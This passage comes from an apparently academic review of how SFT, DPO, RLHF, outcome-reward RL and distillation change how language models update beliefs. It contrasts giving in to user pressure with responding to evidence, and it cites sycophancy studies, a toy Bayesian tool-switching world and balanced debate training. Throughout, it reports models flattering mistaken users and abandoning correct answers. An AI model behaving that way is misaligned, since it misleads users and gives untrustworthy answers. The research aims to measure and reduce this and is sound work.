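Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used models' internal activations to measure how strongly beliefs resist revision. They trained classifiers to estimate whether a model would still treat a statement as true after assuming another statement that it didn't reject. A belief is stable if it survives most such assumptions. In most matched pairs of base and instruct models, the instruct model's beliefs were more stable, but the size of the difference varied, and in some pairs the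 base model's beliefs were more stable. In separate tests on instruct models, less stable beliefs usually moved more when a user disagreed. The average effect was in this direction in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but it was clearly above zero in only 11. Dies and colleagues caution that a wrong belief that resisted all contrary evidence would also count as highly stable.

None of these comparisons isolates RLHF. Goyal and colleagues used only SFT, and their results show that it can raise or lower how much a model follows its prompt by tens of percentage points. The other studies compare base models with finished instruct models, so preference tuning might have added to the effect of SFT, reversed some of it or done nothing.

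Most of the models are also small by current standards. Pandere and colleagues' models have 3 to 4 billion parameters, Goyal and colleagues' have about 7 billion, and the largest in EoBench has about 30 billion. Since larger Llama and Gemma models followed false claims less, the rates probably don't apply to the strongest current systems. The gap between base and instruct versions might be larger or smaller in those systems, and outside researchers can't measure it unless developers release the base models.

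## What reward training does to updating

Experiments have found that training with rewards can make a model update either more or less when its prompt contradicts it. Rewarding human approval may favour agreeing with a user who is wrong, while rewarding correct outcomes favours changing an answer when the change is likely to be right. Many current models have had both kinds of training, so the two effects need to be considered separately.

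### How approval comes to reward agreement

The usual account goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023). As Shapira and colleagues summarise it, people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

Shapira and colleagues worked out when such preferences lead a reward model to score agreement highly. It depends on the log-odds that judges prefer a reply that agrees with the user over one that corrects them, averaged across such pairs, so a majority preference for agreement isn't enough. Suppose judges prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time on nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time on the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction.

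One test of how often real reward models favour agreement used 64 generated replies endorsing a user's wrong answer and 64 correcting it for each question, all scored with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several sampled replies raised agreement on those questions and lowered it on the others. A checkpoint trained by RLHF with a separate reward model also agreed with mistaken users more often than its SFT counterpart. This is one of the few direct comparisons of SFT with RLHF proper, but the only contrary text in it was a user's opinion or doubt.

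Counting how often a model agrees with the user can also hide a change in updating. Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital gives Sydney a probability of 0.10, which rises to 0.14 when the user says "I think it's Sydney", a log-odds shift of 0.4 nats. Judges prefer Canberra in both cases, but some of them dislike answers that contradict the user. Training therefore moves the log-odds towards Canberra by 3 nats when the user gives no opinion, but by only 1 nat when the user suggests Sydney. The probabilities of Sydney become 0.006 and 0.057. The tuned model agrees with the user less often than before, but the user's opinion now shifts its log-odds by 2.4 nats instead of 0.4.

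### Opposite results from two training chains

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, followed two chains stage by stage. They chose 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then had a user dispute the answer. Eleven of the challenges, such as "Are you sure?" or "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong", named no alternative, and six others named a wrong option. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that the models abandoned.

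| After | Olmo 3 7B, no option named | Olmo 3 7B, wrong option named | Tulu 3 8B, no option named | Tulu 3 8B, wrong option named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.5 | 97.5 | 11.4 | 71.4 |
| DPO | 31.6 | 96.7 | 7.0 | 61.2 |
| Outcome-reward RL | 33.0 | 94.5 | 5.3 | 65.7 |

When the user named no alternative, DPO more than doubled how often Olmo gave in, but made Tulu give in less often. Outcome-reward RL after DPO changed these rates little. When the user named a wrong option, Olmo already gave in almost every time after SFT alone, so DPO had little room to increase the rate.

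The difference between the chains came largely from the preference data. In almost half of Olmo's pairs, the preferred reply came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Blank and colleagues found that the larger model gave in to challenges 13.6% of the time and the smaller one 0.6%. DPO made Olmo more like the larger model and less like the smaller one, including in how often it gave in. When the researchers trained Olmo on these pairs with the labels swapped, its rate of giving in fell to 0.6%, but its accuracy on the full question set dropped from 56% to 39%.

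The test on Tulu is more convincing. It started from the same SFT checkpoint and used Tulu's own DPO prompts, but took the replies from the two Qwen models. The rate of giving in to a challenge rose from 11.4% to 27.0%, whereas Tulu's original DPO data had lowered it to 7.0%. DPO can therefore raise or lower this rate, even with the same starting model and prompts.

Judges' preference for agreement doesn't explain the rise in Olmo. Only 11 of the 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model giving in wrongly. When just one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that reply was preferred only 10.6% of the time. The model learned to back down even though the pairs mostly favoured correcting users. This doesn't refute Sharma and colleagues, because their finding concerns human judges and no human chose between the two Qwen models' replies.

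These rates are also a poor measure of updating on evidence, because every original answer was correct. Some of the challenges cite an expert, a textbook or research, so the average mixes plain pressure with claims that would deserve some weight if they came from a trustworthy source.

### Separating pressure from evidence

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari et al., 2025) measured sycophancy as a departure from Bayesian updating. Models forecast how conversations would end and judged whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable. Each model stated a probability given some evidence, then again after reading that a third party expected the outcome, and again after reading that the user did. The shift in log-odds between the last two conditions isolates the effect of attributing the opinion to the user. It was about 0.07 nats for GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.35 for Mistral-7B and 1.16 for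 Llama-3.2-1B.

They also asked each model for its prior and its likelihoods, then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability it should have stated. The user's opinion generally increased the error when the model had already moved too far, and reduced it when the model had moved too little. Some of this is arithmetic, since a shift toward the calculated probability reduces the error unless it overshoots. The calculation also leaves out the user's opinion, so a model that gives reasonable weight to a well-informed user gets a larger error.

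Pressure and evidence may be hard to separate through training because models seem to handle them in similar ways. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on multiple-choice questions accompanied by a claim supporting a wrong option. The claim swayed the models much more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record. But the user still had more influence than a neutral third party making the same unsupported claim.

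Telling the models that only a private grader would see their answers made little difference. This is evidence against the idea that they agree in order to please the reader, but approval training could still have contributed, because a habit learned from human judges could persist when no user will see the answer.

Models that resisted the user also tended to resist better sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted suggestions from the user 21% of the time and from a credible source 27% of the time, while the rates for Claude Sonnet 5 were 78% and 98%. On half of these questions the model had started with a wrong answer and the suggestion was right, so some of Opus 5's resistance was a mistake. Instructions against sycophancy lowered both rates, and the two drops had a correlation of 0.87. In open models, removing a small set of weights that supported sycophancy also made the models less responsive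 to corrections from reliable sources. A reward that only penalised giving in to users would probably have the same side effect, as Ma and colleagues found when they used DPO to discourage giving in.

### Following a hint or copying a number

*Resisting Correction* (Cataneo, 2026) argues that RLHF makes models ignore corrections in ordinary conversation. Cataneo had the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.2-3B solve 500 school mathematics problems. He then inserted an outside estimate of how likely the answer was to be right, and asked for the model's confidence in several ways. The table covers the low estimates, which averaged 27% for the base model and 25% for the instruct model.

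| How the prompt asked for confidence | Base: average reply | Base: correlation with hint | Instruct: average reply | Instruct: correlation with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You MUST report" the hint | 27% | 1.000 | 25% | 0.926 |
| Explain the hint, then report it | 27% | 0.998 | 42% | 0.528 |
| Choose the lower value | 90% | 0.022 | 25% | 0.954 |
| "How confident are you?" | not given | not given | 65% | 0.036 |

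The instruct model repeated the hint when told to and largely ignored it when asked naturally. Cataneo treats the base model's perfect correlation as a sign that it could accept corrections before RLHF. But a model told to report 27% only has to copy a number from the prompt. When told to choose the lower of two values, the base model answered 90% on average, perhaps because it copied the other number. The instruct model did this task almost perfectly, so it was better at using the hint when copying wasn't enough.

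Cataneo describes the base model as compliant in natural conversation too, but his results table has no figures for that condition, so the main comparison is incomplete. Even with those figures, the design couldn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the two versions of the model differ in all of their post-training.

The correlation of 0.036 is also weak evidence of stubbornness, because it covers only hints below 50% and a narrow range makes a low correlation more likely. The gap of 40 percentage points between hint and reply is more informative, but Cataneo doesn't report the model's confidence without a hint. A reply of 65% is a substantial update if that confidence was 95%, but no update if it was already 65%. Each problem appeared with low, medium and high hints whether or not the answer was right, so the hints carried no information about correctness, and ignoring them would not have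 reduced the model's accuracy.

### Outcome rewards with a known prior

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues built a toy world in which they knew the prior, the strength of the evidence and the best response. An agent has to get past an obstacle, such as a locked chest, using one of two tools, such as a key and a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a changed world, the key never works and the hammer does. A failure with the key looks the same in both worlds, so the agent can't tell from it whether it was unlucky or the world has changed.

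If locks change with probability v, the probability that this one has changed after k failures of the key is

π(k) = v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2ᵏ).

The key always fails if the lock has changed and fails with probability 0.2 if it hasn't, so each failure is 5-to-1 evidence of a change. With v = 0.05, the probability of a changed lock rises from 5% to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. On the last attempt, the hammer succeeds with probability π and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − π). The hammer is better once π passes 0.44, so a good agent tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

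The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games in which a scripted player knew v and switched after k failures with probability π(k). They then trained the models with outcome-reward RL, using a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time and 0 otherwise. The table shows the probability the models assigned to the hammer as a share of the total for the two tools.

| Chance that a lock has changed | Failures so far | Bayes' rule | Before RL | After RL | Better choice |
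|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% | Key |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% | Hammer |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% | Hammer |

RL made the models less likely to switch when the evidence was too weak to justify switching and more likely to switch when it was strong enough. A researcher who tested only the one-failure case on the reliable lock would have concluded that RL reduced updating, and one who tested only the two-failure case would have concluded that RL increased it.

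The second failure shifted the models' log-odds by about 1.5 nats before RL, close to the 1.61 that Bayes' rule requires, and by about 3.4 nats afterwards. The models no longer matched the correct probabilities because the reward depended only on whether they chose well. The switch point, where the models reached even odds, moved much less, from about 1.84 failures before RL to 1.65 after it (interpolating between one and two failures). The hammer becomes the better choice at 1.69. These fractions are only a guide because failures come in whole numbers, but they suggest that RL mostly sharpened the models' choices around a switch point that was already nearly right.

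### When the right response is rare

The result changed when the training games seldom showed a timely switch. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues mixed in games by a player who switched only after four failures, too late to matter. When 1 in 23 decisions after two failures was a switch, models learned to switch in 9 of 10 RL runs that used small groups of attempts. When at most 1 in 232 was a switch, models learned to do so in none of 90 runs, and RL reduced the already small probability they gave the hammer by a quarter to a half.

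This happens because the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and the algorithm assigns credit by comparing each attempt's reward with the group's average. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, the model learns nothing from the group. If no attempt wins with the hammer, training never makes the model more likely to use it, and keeps rewarding the key in every game where the key works.

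The researchers could predict from the starting model how many groups would contain a successful switch. A run with about 35 such groups had an even chance of learning to switch, compared with about one in ten for a run with 10 groups and nine in ten for a run with 80. Most runs learned to switch for all nine types of obstacle or for none. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that no run had learned before, almost exactly as predicted from the number of groups. More training can therefore teach a model a response that was too rare to learn on a smaller training budget.

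They also tested single decisions in Olmo 3 7B, whose prior comes from real text. Over post-training as a whole, the model became more likely to switch tools after one failure. The final model switched 74% of the time even on the rules it knew best, though it had been told that the right tool fails about 20% of the time. If the model were following Bayes' rule, switching 74% of the time would imply that it started only about 64% confident in the familiar tool. Olmo couldn't play whole games reliably, so the researchers didn't train it on them.

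### What carries over to RLHF

RLHF with a reward model also samples replies, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The toy world is good evidence that this process doesn't inevitably favour the familiar answer, even when that answer earns most of the reward. It also suggests how RLHF could make a model stubborn even if no judge prefers stubbornness. If the model almost never gives up an answer after reading a good document, judges will rarely see it do so and can rarely reward it.

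The toy reward, however, depends only on whether the agent escapes the room. In RLHF, a human judge may not know whether a passage about Sydney is true, and may prefer a confident or agreeable reply. The evidence in the game also comes from the agent's own failed attempts, so the agent has no source to distrust or user to please. The models were small, with at most 85 million parameters.

DPO differs further because it usually learns from replies that other models wrote in advance. It can teach a response that the model being trained would hardly ever sample, so the rule about counting successes doesn't apply to it directly. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also tried a strong version of RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model. With this penalty, runs needed about 1.5 times as many successful groups.

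### Better answers that follow the document less

A model can get better at answering questions from documents while relying less on their contents. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a small student model writes its own replies and a larger teacher model shows it, at each token, what the teacher would have written next. This method has no reward model, but the teacher's predictions act much like a reward on each token.

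They asked questions about scientific papers, then edited the one fact in each paper that determined the answer. The right response was to answer from the edited paper, because each question was about the paper's contents. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. "Kept old answer" is the share of originally correct answers that the model repeated after the edit.

| Training | Correct on original | Correct after edit | Kept old answer |
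|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% |
| SFT on answers | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% |
| SFT on the teacher's reasoning | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% |
| Distillation with paired documents | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% |

Distillation made the model 3.4 points more accurate on the original papers and 5.3 points less accurate on the edited ones. The last column includes only the questions each model got right at first, so it covers different questions for each model. Multiplying it by the first column gives a share of all questions, which can be compared between models. The base model gave the right answer and then kept it after the edit on about 10% of all questions, and the distilled model did so on about 19%.

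Both kinds of SFT also made the model keep its old answers more often, so the effect isn't peculiar to distillation. The effect was larger on questions where the base model already favoured the original answer without seeing the paper. Distillation raised the rate of keeping old answers by about 5 percentage points in the quarter of questions with the weakest prior preference, and by 20 points in the quarter with the strongest. On the original papers, a model could score well with the teacher either by reading the paper or by recalling the answer from memory, much as in Goyal and colleagues' account of SFT.

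Changing the training signal reduced the damage. In the paired version, each question came with two documents supporting different answers, and training added a penalty unless each document made the answer it supported clearly more probable than the other answer. This recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy on edited papers. Showing the teacher exactly which passage mattered worked better. The student then got 52.6% right after the edit and kept its old answer only 14.8% of the time, less often than the base model.

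### Training models to update well

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two models debate trivia questions and scored each reply by how many right answers it led to later in the conversation. They used these scores to build preference pairs and trained models on them with DPO. They balanced pairs that rewarded keeping a right answer with pairs that rewarded giving up a wrong one. The test conversations were split evenly between attempts to talk the model out of a right answer and attempts to talk it out of a wrong one.

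| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: right when it should resist | Llama-3.1-8B: right when it should accept | Llama-3.1-70B: right when it should resist | Llama-3.1-70B: right when it should accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the instruct model | 27.1% | 59.2% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Resisting only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Accepting only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Both | 61.7% | 60.2% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

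Models trained only to resist lost most of their ability to accept a correction. Balanced training greatly improved resistance without that loss, so the trade-off that Ma and colleagues found can be avoided.

The probabilities the balanced 8B model gave to its own answer and to the proposed one predicted with 95.9% accuracy whether it would switch. Neither the entropy of the untrained model's answers nor the apparent confidence of the arguments was a significant predictor. This learned reliance on its own probabilities works well for trivia, where a model often recognises the right answer once someone suggests it. It could fail on news, because a model judging from memory will find a true report of an unexpected event implausible.

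Atwell and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B, using either SFT or DPO, on the stated probabilities that came closest to Bayes' rule. The extra shift when an opinion was the user's rather than a third party's fell from 1.16 nats to 0.12 with SFT and 0.41 with DPO. But the shift caused by a third party's opinion rose from roughly zero to 0.66 and 0.29, so the SFT model treated the two more alike partly because it had begun to follow third parties. The total shift caused by a user's opinion still fell, from 1.16 to 0.78 with SFT and 0.70 with DPO. When the researchers averaged five stated probabilities instead of using one, however, SFT raised the total from 0.51 to 0.77.

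Correct answers may be a poor training target when the evidence leaves real doubt, because they don't show how uncertain a good reasoner would have been. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) found that SFT on the outputs of an ideal Bayesian model produced nearly Bayesian behaviour, while SFT on the true answers fell short of it.

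Outcome rewards have the same weakness. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with an object hidden under one of four cups. After an agent has lifted two cups without finding the object, naming one of the other two is a guess with a 50% chance of being right. An outcome reward gives full credit for a lucky guess. The paper's method calculates the exact probabilities from the evidence so far and penalises the guess whether or not it turns out to be right.

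This reward raised the accuracy of three vision-language models on all three sets of visual puzzles, while the ordinary outcome reward lowered it on average. The trained agents answered too early much less often. When the evidence was insufficient and they had just written that several answers remained possible, they answered anyway in 0.1% to 2.2% of turns, compared with 3% to 68% for the untrained models. But their written beliefs were not consistently more accurate, and neither were their answers when they had the same amount of evidence. The training taught the agents to act on their beliefs and wait for more evidence, but not to draw better conclusions from it. Reinforcement learning on the rule and circuit puzzles in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* is a better example of improved updating, because the trained models more often revised their lists of hypotheses correctly.

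Whether reward training increases or reduces updating depends on which responses it rewards and on whether the test applies pressure or presents evidence. DPO made Olmo 3 back down more often when challenged, but that doesn't show it would follow a well-supported passage more readily. The studies of preference tuning mostly measure responses to what users say, while the clearest results on evidence come from distillation and outcome rewards. RLHF could therefore make a model more responsive to its user and less responsive to a document, and testing only one of these would miss the other change.
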